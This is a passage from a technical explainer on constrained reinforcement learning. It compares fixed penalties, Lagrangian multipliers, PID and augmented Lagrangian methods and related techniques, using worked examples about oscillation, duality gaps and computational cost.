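Only the last row, where both weights are 1, allows the right behaviour, but it also allows any other behaviour, because the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is. The duality theorem still holds, since subtracting a third for each requirement leaves 1/3, the largest share of time the agent can spend at R0 while meeting both requirements. The developer therefore learns the best policy's value but not how that policy behaves.

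Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a general reason to expect such ties. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that never randomises, whereas the best policy for a constrained problem often has to randomise. At the right penalty weight, the best constrained policy is always among the policies with the highest penalised reward. If it has to randomise, some policy that never randomises must earn the same penalised reward.

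They argue that the problem is not contrived. Many tasks, such as patrolling, do require dividing time between places, but the sharp jumps arise partly from using a simple world with only three places.

### Lagrangian methods share the difficulty

A Lagrangian method finds the right multiplier λ automatically, but the tie occurs at that value. In the delivery robot example with B at 16, suppose again that training always finds the best policy for the current λ. The multiplier starts at 0, and the step size is 0.01. Each update with A raises λ by 0.35, and each update with C lowers it by 0.20. After the first update, λ repeats a cycle of eleven updates, four with A and seven with C.

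Over the cycle, the average cost is exactly 25 and the average return is 17.3, the best achievable. The changing multiplier produces this ideal mix by alternating between A and C during training, but when training stops, the robot is left with only one of them.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained a standard Lagrangian method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 short runs. In R1, the agent switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy solves the problem, but the requirements held on average over the runs. The difference between the average policy and the final one therefore matters even when training works as intended.

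### Averaging policies, or showing the agent its multiplier

One solution is to average the behaviour of the policies that training passes through, by saving them and picking one at random for each episode. Two saved policies are enough for the robot, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that storing the whole sequence is generally impractical. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because the averaged parameters need not produce the averaged behaviour.

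The paper's solution is to make the multiplier part of what the agent observes. During training, the program draws multipliers at random and teaches one network the best behaviour for each. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger input, so any standard algorithm will work. In use, the agent starts with multipliers of zero, acts for a while, updates them by the usual rule, and acts on the new values, repeating this for as long as it runs.

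The multipliers then record how far behind the agent is on each requirement, growing while it falls behind and shrinking while it is ahead. In the monitoring problem, λ₁ rises while the agent neglects R1. Once λ₁ is above 1 and higher than λ₂, the agent goes to R1 and stays until the shortfall has shrunk. A standard Lagrangian method also reacts to a growing multiplier, but it must relearn the behaviour each time. In the experiment, relearning took about 8,000 runs after λ₁ had passed 1.

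Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best by an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that each period between updates gives an unbiased measure of the current policy. They tested the method on a square area with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. The agent met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

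This guarantee covers each long run, so it is stronger than one for an average over many runs. But someone has to keep measuring the constraint cost after training, and the network has to learn a family of behaviours. Measurement is easy for a robot that counts its own hazardous steps, but a lender that learns only years later who repaid would have to act on outdated multipliers.

### What this means for the reward hypothesis

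The tie is also the basis of Szepesvári's objection to the hypothesis that a single reward can express any goal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that one only has to find the right multipliers, add up the rewards and solve the resulting ordinary problem.

Szepesvári compares the problem to a game of rock-paper-scissors between Alice and Bob. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, even if she always plays rock. But if Bob can change his strategy in response, only an even mix protects her from losing on average. Similarly, the right multipliers make many policies score equally well, and the best choice is the policy that would still do well if the multipliers could change.

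A small example shows why randomness can be necessary. An agent starts in a left state with probability 0.75 and otherwise in a right state, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but −1 on a second score, whose average must not be negative. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns 1 on both. An agent that always moves from the left violates the requirement, and one that never moves earns an average reward of 0.25. The best policy moves from the left a third of the time and earns an average of 0.5. The best probability of moving depends on how often the agent starts on the left, whereas a problem without such a requirement always has a policy that is best for every starting state.

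Random behaviour makes decisions hard to explain or account for, and Szepesvári gives the example of customers whose treatment depends on chance. But even checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. A compromise is possible because, in a finite, discounted problem with n limits, some best policy needs to randomise in at most n situations.

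The proof behind Szepesvári's objection shows that, in general, no ordinary problem with *the same situations and actions* can replace the constrained one. The proof does not cover giving the agent additional information, such as its current multipliers, because that changes the situations.

Szepesvári also suggests making the multiplier adapt faster than the policy, which reverses the usual speeds. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the slower of the two settled, and at the usual speeds that is the multiplier. Szepesvári does not give a complete convergence proof for this suggestion.

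### When the agent cannot mix

Ramirez and colleagues go further and argue that in deep learning the penalised and constrained problems generally differ. In their example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos x is as small as possible while sin x stays at or below a limit ε. Since cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, the best x is the one where sin x equals ε. For ε = 0.5, this gives x ≈ 0.52 and cos x ≈ 0.87.

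A fixed penalty minimises cos x + w sin x instead. For every weight, the graph is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Below a weight of 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the limit but leaves cos x at its maximum of 1. At exactly 1, both ends give the same value. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier, 0.58, puts the minimum at x = π/2.

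The zero duality gap theorem does not apply here, because it relies on mixing and x has to be a single number. If a coin toss between 0 and π/2 were possible, sin x and cos x would both average 0.5, and 0.5 is well below 0.87. The best penalised value, at a weight of 1, is also 0.5, so the gap of 0.37 is the improvement that a coin toss would bring if the problem allowed one. The robot has the same kind of gap if it must use one policy throughout, because the best it can do is B's 16, while the lowest bound remains 17.3.

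Neural network policies can output probabilities, so mixing is possible in principle. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap stays small if the network can imitate every policy to within an error ε. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a multiplier of 0.36, their bound on the loss is about 1.4, compared with a maximum return of 100.

But they concede that most networks in the literature do not meet this condition, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it. Such a network can't represent "swerve left or swerve right, with equal probability", because the average of the two is to drive straight ahead. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap grew as they made the policy coarser by forcing it to treat neighbouring squares alike, and the coarsest version never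 learned the task.

The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must do well in the worst case when the developer knows only a range for the environment's probabilities. It gives a small example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

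Ramirez and colleagues are therefore right that a fixed weight may miss the constrained solution, though their example applies less to reinforcement learning than to settings where the answer must be a single set of numbers. They solve the example with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation to an adjustable multiplier term. The squared term bends the arch upwards around the correct point, making that point a minimum. The method found the right x at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

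### Charging only for the excess

An ordinary fixed penalty charges for every unit of cost, including those that the limit allows. A developer can instead charge only for the excess:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - w\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism, and the robot example shows why. If the robot must use one policy throughout, A scores 30 − 35w, while B and C keep their full returns of 16 and 10. Any weight above 0.4 selects B, which no ordinary penalty could do. If the robot may mix policies, any weight above 0.364 selects the best mix. At these weights, going past the limit lowers the score by more than the extra return raises it, and going further below the limit does not reduce the penalty. The range has no upper end, so a weight of 100 gives the same answer as a weight of 1.

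This is an *exact penalty*, meaning that a finite weight produces the constrained solution itself. The weight only has to exceed the multiplier at the solution if the trade-off curve has no dents, but it may have to be higher if mixing is unavailable. In the sine and cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the threshold is 1.73, three times the multiplier.

Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother, but the excess then reaches zero only as the weight grows without bound. The squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty but still increases the return. If the robot can mix behaviours, a weight of 0.01 leaves it 18 steps over the limit, a weight of 0.1 leaves it 1.8 over, and a weight of 1 leaves it 0.18 over.

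A large weight makes an exact penalty sensitive to noise, even though in principle any large enough weight will do and no search is needed. Training estimates the effect of each action from a limited sample, and the weight multiplies the errors in the cost estimates. At a weight of 10, an error of 0.1 in an action's estimated cost counts as much as a full unit of return. The penalty also switches on abruptly. With a limit of 25, a measured average of 24.9 gives cost no weight and 25.1 gives it the full weight, though the difference may be chance. *CSPO* argues that P3O, a method with an exact penalty, needs large enough coefficients, and that large coefficients can amplify errors in the gradient, the estimated direction of improvement.

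*CSPO* combines a squared penalty on the excess with an ordinary multiplier, λ. While the agent is over the limit, the weight on cost is λ plus an amount proportional to the excess. Once the agent is back within the limit, only λ remains. Because λ continues to discourage cost there, the squared penalty doesn't need an enormous weight, and the combined problem keeps the solutions of the original one. *CSPO* also divides the additional penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, so that the correction is smaller where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. This again depends on good estimates, which the paper acknowledges may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly.

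In the formula, the excess is the amount by which an average over episodes exceeds the limit. No single step has an excess, so a developer can't write this penalty into the reward in advance. The training program has to measure the average and switch the penalty on and off accordingly. Developers of language models who penalise only the excess similarly have to choose whether to measure it on an average or on a single answer.

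### Adding the cost so far to the agent's input

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, apply the charge to each episode instead. The agent observes the total cost it has incurred so far, and the reward changes once that total exceeds the budget:

- While the total is within the budget, the agent receives the ordinary reward.
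- On the step that takes it over, the program subtracts w times the whole total, including the part within the budget.
- On later steps, it subtracts w times each new cost.

An episode within the budget therefore receives no penalty, and one that exceeds it receives a penalty of w times its full cost. The agent needs the additional input because the same action in the same place would otherwise sometimes bring a heavy penalty and sometimes none, for no reason that the agent could observe. The input also lets the agent take risks early on and become careful as the budget runs out.

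Jiang and colleagues prove that a finite weight guarantees an expected cost within the limit. A sufficient weight is

$$w \;\ge\; \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\varphi^*}$$

Here Ψ* is the best return without any limit, and Ψ̄ is the best return if no episode may exceed the budget. The denominator φ* is the limit minus the highest average cost that episodes within the budget can contribute. If the cost of each of the robot's policies does not vary between episodes, the formula gives (30 − 16)/(25 − 24) = 14, but any weight above 0.23 is enough, because A then scores less than B. If some policy had a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, the denominator would be zero and the theorem would give no finite weight. The theorem is therefore more useful for proving that a weight exists than for choosing one.

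This method makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires. At any weight above 0.23, the robot always uses B, with a return of 16, even though the limit on the average allows a mix with a return of 17.3. An episode over the budget receives the full penalty even if episodes under the budget would offset the excess. Jiang and colleagues show that as the weight goes to infinity, the agent solves a different problem, in which no episode may exceed the budget.

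The same feature appears in their own worked example, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a later version of the work. An agent chooses between three routes with a cost budget of 4, and must take each route at least 10% of the time. Two routes give a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third gives 3 at a cost of 3. As Jiang and colleagues raise the penalty weight in small steps, their method reaches a safe policy at 1.1, while an ordinary penalty needs 2.6. They count the lower weight as an advantage, but both methods arrive at the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and earns an average reward of 4. Taking it half the time would earn an average of 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4, the full budget.

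If the requirement applies to each episode, this caution is correct, and the method fits better than a limit on the average. The method can also limit how often episodes exceed the budget d. A weight of (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(αd) ensures that at most a fraction α of them do. For the robot and a fraction of 1%, the weight is 56. If the penalty is instead proportional to the excess alone, the method solves a problem with a limit on the expected excess per episode. The developer can't set that limit directly, because it depends on the weight in a way that can only be learned by training.

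The original penalty also jumps when the cost exceeds the budget. With a weight of 0.5 and a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 25 receives no penalty, while one with a cost of 26 receives a penalty of 13. Two nearly identical episodes can therefore give the agent very different feedback, which makes learning noisier. Penalising only the excess would reduce the 13 to 0.5.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues adjust the weight during training. Their program for discrete actions multiplies it by 0.95 whenever all recent episodes have stayed within the budget, down to a minimum, to make the agent less cautious. Their second program, Safe SAC, also restricts the agent to actions whose predicted total cost fits the budget. On two simulated navigation tasks, Safe SAC had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. Since Safe SAC combines the penalty with this restriction, the result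 does not isolate the penalty's effect.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adapts the idea to tasks that never end. The agent observes a running debt, which rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below, so good periods can offset bad ones. Each step's reward includes the change in a penalty on the debt, so the total penalty over a run depends only on the debt that remains at the end.

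The penalty is quadratic for small debts and linear for large ones, a shape known as a *Huber* function. If it were quadratic throughout, the penalty added by each further violation would keep growing with the debt, and the rewards would become too large for the proof to hold. The linear section caps the penalty added at each step. An earlier method used an infinite penalty instead, which suits a budget that the agent must never exceed.

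Yu and colleagues prove that after T steps, with high probability, the total violation and the total loss of reward are each at most proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero. A single unchanging reward can thus enforce a limit on an average, as long as the agent can observe its accumulated violation. So far the result applies only to problems with finitely many situations and actions, and the number of calculations grows as T^2.5, which is a factor of 10^15 for a million steps.

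## Why do constrained methods swing between breaking the limit and overcaution?

In the previous section, a Lagrangian method cycled between two distant policies because no single policy was right for the delivery robot. Swings also occur when the agent can adjust its behaviour smoothly and one policy is exactly right. The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it rises for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the agent gets back within it, when a lower value would be enough. This high penalty makes the agent cut its cost further than necessary. λ then falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit, by which time λ is too low to stop the cost from going past it.

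### A circle around the right answer

The smallest problem that behaves this way is to make a number x as large as possible while keeping it at or below d. Here x is both the return and the cost, so the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − d). The solution is x = d with λ = 1, the price at which one more unit of x brings exactly as much as it costs. Suppose that a program updates both numbers at once, with step size η:

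$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(x-d)$$

Write u for x − d and v for λ − 1, so that the target is (0, 0). After one step, the squared distance from the target is

$$(u-\eta v)^2 + (v+\eta u)^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(u^2+v^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), and the pair spirals outwards. With η = 0.1, the distance grows from 0.5 to about 0.82 in 100 steps.

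| Step | x − d | λ | State of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 1.00 | Over the limit, λ rising |
| 16 | −0.01 | 1.54 | Limit just met, λ near its peak |
| 32 | −0.59 | 0.97 | Most cautious, λ falling |
| 47 | −0.02 | 0.37 | Back at the limit, λ near its lowest |
| 63 | +0.68 | 1.00 | Further over the limit than at the start |

A smaller step size only slows the growth. With η = 0.05, the pair needs 200 steps to travel as far round the circle, and the distance grows to 0.64. If the program instead updates x first and uses the new x to update λ, the pair stops spiralling outward but keeps circling, so x never settles.

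Most real problems damp the swings somewhat. When extra cost brings less and less extra return, the policy update itself pulls the agent back towards the target. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the general case with the equation of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, whose damping comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. In the problem above, both are straight lines, so there is no damping. With neural networks, the damping is often too weak. Stooke and colleagues saw swings, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments where they tried the standard method.

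### The average policy and the last one

Over the first 100 steps of the example, x averages 0.04 below the limit. But a developer who stopped at step 63 would have an x 0.68 above the limit, and one who stopped at step 100 would be 0.70 below it. The average is close to the limit because each update adds η times the excess to λ, so the average excess over T steps equals the total change in λ divided by ηT. As long as λ stays within bounds, the average excess must shrink towards zero as T grows, even if the individual policies keep swinging widely.

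Many convergence theorems rely on this fact. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees therefore cover a policy picked at random from all those produced during training, any one of which may break the limit badly. Developers normally deploy the last policy, which a *last-iterate* guarantee does cover.

Such guarantees usually require a change to the problem. One option is to let the multiplier leak, by shrinking it slightly at every step:

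$$\lambda \leftarrow (1-\eta\mu)\,\lambda + \eta\,(x-d)$$

In the small example, the spiral now turns inwards if μ is larger than η. But the resting point has moved, because λ can stay at 1 only if x exceeds d by μ. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, x and λ take about 550 steps to halve their distance from the resting point, and x ends up 0.1 over the limit. Making μ and η ten times smaller reduces that error to 0.01, but halving the distance then takes about 55,000 steps.

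Lu and colleagues combine a leak with a small bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in the choice of actions. The bonus gives every value of λ exactly one best policy, which removes the ties described in the previous section. They start from *dual descent*, which trains the policy almost to the optimum for the current λ, updates λ once, and repeats. It ends by training the policy to deploy, using the final λ.

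Dual descent needs a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, to come within ε of both the best return and the limits. With only one policy update per update of the multiplier λ, roughly as in ordinary Lagrangian methods, the proven number grows as 1/ε⁵, or as 1/ε^3.5 if the first policy is already close to the best one for the initial λ. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of updates by 4 for dual descent, by 32 with one policy update per λ update, and by about 11 if that method also starts from such a policy. Making two policy updates per λ update lowers the exponent from 3.5 to 2.75.

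These proofs also drop an assumption that many earlier ones needed, that an episode may begin in any state. A robot that always starts from its charging dock violates that assumption. The new guarantees apply only to policies stored as tables or computed from a weighted sum of fixed features, not to neural networks. In a test with two actions and one constraint, a standard method kept oscillating, while dual descent with a single policy update per round reached the best return with no violation. The developer has to choose the entropy bonus, the leak, and the number of policy updates in each round and at the end, as well as the usual step sizes.

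### Reacting to the present: PID control

Engineers have long known the problem from thermostats and cruise controls. A controller that reacts only to the sum of past errors is called an *integral* controller, and when it is badly tuned it lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls, as λ does in the table. The standard remedy is *PID control*, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its trend. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

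$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J_C-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\,\max(0,\;\text{recent rise in } J_C)\big)$$

Here I is the running sum of excesses, which the program keeps at or above zero. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

In the small example, adding K(x − d) to the price multiplies the squared distance by roughly 1 − ηK + η² per step instead of 1 + η². With K = 1, the distance falls from 0.5 to about 0.005 in 100 steps. Unlike the leak, this term does not move the target, because it is zero when x equals d.

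In the earlier PPO-Lagrangian example, the penalty weight λ rose from 1 to 1.525 after a batch with an average cost of 40, then fell to 1.35 after a batch with a cost of 20. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 would make the two weights 2.275 and 1.10, so the penalty is heavier while the agent is over the limit and drops as soon as the agent is back within it. If the cost then climbs from 20 to 24, a derivative term with K_D = 0.05 adds 0.2 to the weight before the cost exceeds the limit again.

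Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting in their main comparisons. With a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, they varied K_I from 0.0001 to 1. Raising K_I alone made the swings smaller and faster but lowered the return. In a related task, a K_I of 0.1 made the weight on cost swing between its extremes, so the agent couldn't learn steadily from the reward. Adding a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the swings without lowering the return. On all four tasks in the comparison, the proportional term reduced the total cost above the limit during training at every K_I below 0.1.

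The derivative term prevented overshoot in other runs. Achiam also reports a test in which the limit jumped from 10 to 35 after five million steps. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less.

The PID version has more settings to choose than the ordinary method, which has one step size. It has three gains, two smoothing constants and a delay, set to 15 training rounds, over which the program measures the rise in cost. The gains also depend on the scale of the reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 requires gains ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Training then went almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

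*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, however, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, both versions earned an average return of 2.91, with average costs of 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for the ordinary multiplier.

### A multiplier without memory

Recalculating λ from scratch after each batch would keep past excesses from accumulating in it. But the obvious way to do this, choosing the λ that minimises the Lagrangian, makes the swings worse, because that λ jumps from zero to the highest permitted value as soon as the cost passes the limit.

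Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the jump with a smooth response called SDLA. It combines the average cost c with a second average m, which gives more weight to episodes that scored well after the penalty. Between zero and its maximum, the multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big)$$

Suppose every episode in a batch has the same cost, so that m equals c. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.04, the multiplier is zero up to a cost of 12.5, 0.6 at a cost of 20, 1 at 25 and 1.4 at 30. SDLA therefore starts to discourage cost well before the agent reaches the limit, and no accumulated penalty remains afterwards.

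But without the backlog a violation can persist indefinitely, which is why Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term in their controller. In the example, SDLA settles exactly at the limit only if the multiplier needed there happens to be 1. If it takes a multiplier of 2 to keep the agent within the limit, the cost will settle above 25, and if 0.5 is enough, it will settle below. The theory confirms this, since the method finds the best constrained policy if β equals the right multiplier divided by the weighted cost. This brings back part of the difficulty of choosing a fixed penalty weight, although an error in β does less harm because λ still responds to the cost.

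The program needs no step size for λ, but the developer must choose β, the maximum multiplier and a constant that controls the weighting of episodes. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, PPO with SDLA earned a higher average reward than human players in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than theirs. These results are evidence of good final performance, but a comparison with people cannot show how much the smoother multiplier contributed.

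### Adding curvature to the policy's objective

The squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian can also provide damping, through the policy update. In the small example, subtracting (ρ/2)(x − d)² from the Lagrangian changes the update of x exactly as a proportional term with K = ρ does, so both damp the circular motion equally.

The squared penalty and the PID multiplier behave differently when the cost is a nonlinear function of the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the squared penalty then has a side effect that may weaken the damping. However, the penalty can decrease during a round of training, as soon as the updated policy is predicted to have a lower cost, whereas a PID multiplier stays fixed until the next measurement.

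For a limit that the agent may stay below, the usual form of the augmented Lagrangian gives cost a weight of

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

With λ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and a limit of 25, the weight is 2 at a cost of 30, 1 at 25 and 0 at 20.

When a policy exceeds the limit, however, a squared penalty can push it too far back, because the penalty pushes harder where the policy has less distance to cover. Suppose the cost is 10 over the limit. In a steep region, where moving the policy's parameters by one unit changes the cost by 50, the limit is 0.2 units away. In a flat region, where the same move changes the cost by 5, the limit is 2 units away. The push is proportional to the excess times the steepness, so it is ten times stronger in the steep region, even though the policy has to move only a tenth as far.

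The division by the squared steepness in *CSPO*, mentioned in the previous section, makes the push proportional to the distance instead. A new setting α, between 0 and 1, determines what fraction of the excess the correction aims to remove. The tests covered nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds, a limit of 25 and ten million steps per run. They also measured how long each method took to get back within the limit, in *epochs*, of 20,000 steps. Averaging the reported figures over the nine tasks gives the following comparison:

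| Method | Epochs to return within the limit | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.3 | 115 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 8.5 | 126 |
| PPO with an augmented Lagrangian | 4.3 | 117 |
| CSPO | 4.5 | 78 |

The whole gain in recovery speed comes from the ordinary augmented Lagrangian. Dividing by the steepness seems instead to reduce the number of violations by about a third. CSPO also had the highest return among the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks. In steering a simple robot to a goal, for example, it earned 23.8 and the augmented Lagrangian 23.1. It did worse on HalfCheetah, a running task, where it earned 2,008 and the PID method 2,798, both within the limit.

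Most of these methods have been tested mainly by their inventors, on Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium, and a rival method's results can depend heavily on who runs it. In the tests of CSPO, the PID method scored 6.4 on the navigation task just mentioned, compared with 21.8 for plain PPO-Lagrangian. This is hard to reconcile with Stooke and colleagues' finding that the proportional term kept returns high over a wide range of settings. The PID gains used in the later tests may have been poorly suited to those tasks.

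CSPO's own setting, α, also needed adjusting, to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. Automatically setting α to the fraction by which the cost exceeds the limit controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the return. The program also smooths and caps its noisy estimates of steepness.

### Learning from old experience

PPO discards each batch of experience after one round of training. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, store and reuse experience from earlier policies, so they need to collect less. But they also make the swings worse, because data from policies that behaved differently make the cost estimates less accurate. Errors in those estimates can push both the policy and the multiplier in the wrong direction.

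*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests a second reason. An agent that has spent most of its training outside the limit has unreliable estimates of the reward available within the limit, and each time it swings out again, it loses the chance to improve them. The paper's method therefore gives the policy an example to imitate. For each stored situation, the program tries random variations of the policy's action and selects the one with the lowest sum of predicted excess cost and a weight times the size of the change.

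Suppose the weight is 1 and the policy's action has a predicted excess of 5. A change of size 2 that leaves an excess of 1 has a total of 2 + 1 = 3, while a change of size 4 that removes the excess has a total of 4. The program picks the smaller change and trains the policy to move towards the altered action. The agent never carries out the altered action directly, so the method guides training but does not filter unsafe actions.

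The additional pressure has its own multiplier, which the program keeps after the policy returns within the limit so that it can be used at the next violation. Adding the method to SAC and TD3 substantially reduced violations and swings on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and returns were similar or better. Developers have to set the number and spread of the variations and the weight on their size.

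However, the method may be stricter than the original limit because it checks the predicted cost of individual actions rather than the average. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same only if it already satisfies this extra condition.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian for off-policy training. The policy is a *diffusion model*, which produces an action by refining random noise in steps. It can mix very different actions, such as the left and right swerves in the previous section. The Lagrangian guides every refinement step, so a swing in λ distorts the whole process. The squared penalty makes the guidance smoother near the limit but adds one new setting, ρ. In tests, the method had competitive returns and consistently fewer violations than earlier methods.

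Cheng and colleagues also state that, with the right multiplier, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. That can't hold in general for a limit on an average, because they penalize each action separately. With a limit of 25, a policy that chooses equally often between actions with costs of 10 and 40 is penalized even though its average cost is exactly 25.

### When the environment keeps changing

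All the methods so far assume that the right multiplier is constant. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) studies what happens when it changes. The motivating example is an agent that bids for advertising space and has to spend a set budget each day, while traffic and competition rise and fall between night and evening.

Some of this variation changes the *level* of spending, regardless of what the agent does. The correct value of λ then changes too, so no step size can or should keep λ constant. Other variation changes the *sensitivity* of spending, meaning how much more the agent spends when it bids higher. This kind can make the swings grow exponentially because of a flaw in how Lagrangian programs are usually built.

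The updates to the policy and the multiplier λ use different information. The policy learns from a cost estimator trained on recent data, which lags behind a changing environment, while λ responds to measured costs, which don't lag. If both updates reflected the same change in sensitivity, its effects would cancel. When they reflect different changes, the mismatch can amplify the oscillation between policy and multiplier, most strongly if the environment varies at twice the oscillation's natural frequency. A child pumps a playground swing in the same way, by standing and squatting twice per cycle.

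In a simplified linear model, training tolerates less mismatch when the multiplier's step size is larger relative to the policy's. The tolerance shrinks with the square root of the ratio between the two. The convergence proofs assume that this ratio is very small, but Baelde found default settings that put it at up to 117 in two widely used code libraries and 167 in a third. If the curvature of the return and the average sensitivity of the cost both equal 1 in the model, a mismatch of about 18% makes the swings grow at a ratio of 117. At a ratio of 1 or less, no amount of mismatch can make them grow.

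A smaller step size for λ gives more protection but slows the response to real changes. Using the same estimate for both updates removes the problem, though any bias in the estimate then becomes a lasting error. If the estimated cost is 3 units too low, the agent will settle 3 units over the limit.

Baelde tested these predictions on a SAC agent with a multiplier. At the ratios the model predicted, λ began to swing at half the frequency of the environment, and a cost estimator that kept up with the measurements suppressed this. A proportional term also stopped most of these swings, although the model had predicted that it would not help. This worked because λ kept hitting its floor of zero, which the model leaves out. However, the agent did not recover most of the lost return.

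## How much more computation does constrained training need?

Damping the swings of a constrained method gives the developer more settings to choose, and choosing them may take several training runs. A fixed penalty needs a search too, for its weight. Which approach is more expensive depends on what one counts:

- the computation in a single run
- the number of runs before the developer has an acceptable policy
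- the experience, meaning the number of steps the agent takes in its environment

Gathering experience in a simulator only takes more computation, but on a physical robot it takes operating time and wears the hardware. A method that needs fewer steps on the robot may therefore be worth using even if it requires more computation.

### A single run

A fixed penalty adds almost no computation to a PPO run, because the program only subtracts the weighted cost from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, which is one number, and a cost estimator, which is usually a neural network. Plain PPO already trains two networks, the policy and the value estimator, so if all three are the same size, the third network increases the training work by about half. The whole run grows by a smaller proportion, because the program also spends time simulating the environment. If network training takes a fifth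 of the run, the third network makes the run about 10% longer.

Ramirez and colleagues compared training times for the Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty on two problems. For a classifier that had to assign at least 70% of its inputs to one class, the median time rose from 5.40 seconds with the fixed penalty to 5.68 with the Lagrangian method, or 5.2%. For a network that had to recognise handwritten digits with at least half of its connections switched off, it rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, or 1.6%. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Both problems are supervised, meaning that the model learns from labelled examples instead of by trial and error. Such a model doesn't need an estimator to predict future costs, so these times exclude the part of PPO-Lagrangian that takes the most computation.

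CPO's extra computation comes from solving a small constrained problem at each update. TRPO, its predecessor without a cost limit, runs the conjugate gradient method once per update to find the best direction for return. CPO runs it one more time for each cost limit. With only one limit, the remaining work is easy because a formula solves the small problem. Achiam and colleagues used this formula in their tests.

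TRPO's running time suggests that this kind of calculation need not be slow. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) compared TRPO with PPO on six simulated robots with no cost limits, and TRPO took between 0.95 and 1.03 times as long. *SHAPO* (2026) adds a TRPO step to each update of a Lagrangian method with a PID multiplier, which lengthened the update from 4 to 5.5 seconds. Training ran for ten million steps, and collecting them took most of the running time even with five copies of the environment in parallel. If each update used 20,000 steps, the extra 1.5 seconds would add about 12 minutes to the run.

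However, CPO took two to three times as long in the fairness simulations discussed later. A gap this large is more likely when the environment is quick to simulate, because updates then take up more of the training time.

Stopping the conjugate gradient method early shortens CPO's calculation but makes it less accurate. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that 20 iterations kept the agent within its limit better than 10, but its experiments used 10 to save computation.

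*Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (2023) timed several constrained methods on the same tasks. CUP, like PPO-Lagrangian, avoids CPO's matrix calculation. DDPG and SAC are off-policy algorithms, each used here with a multiplier. The table gives the average training time in seconds over five runs.

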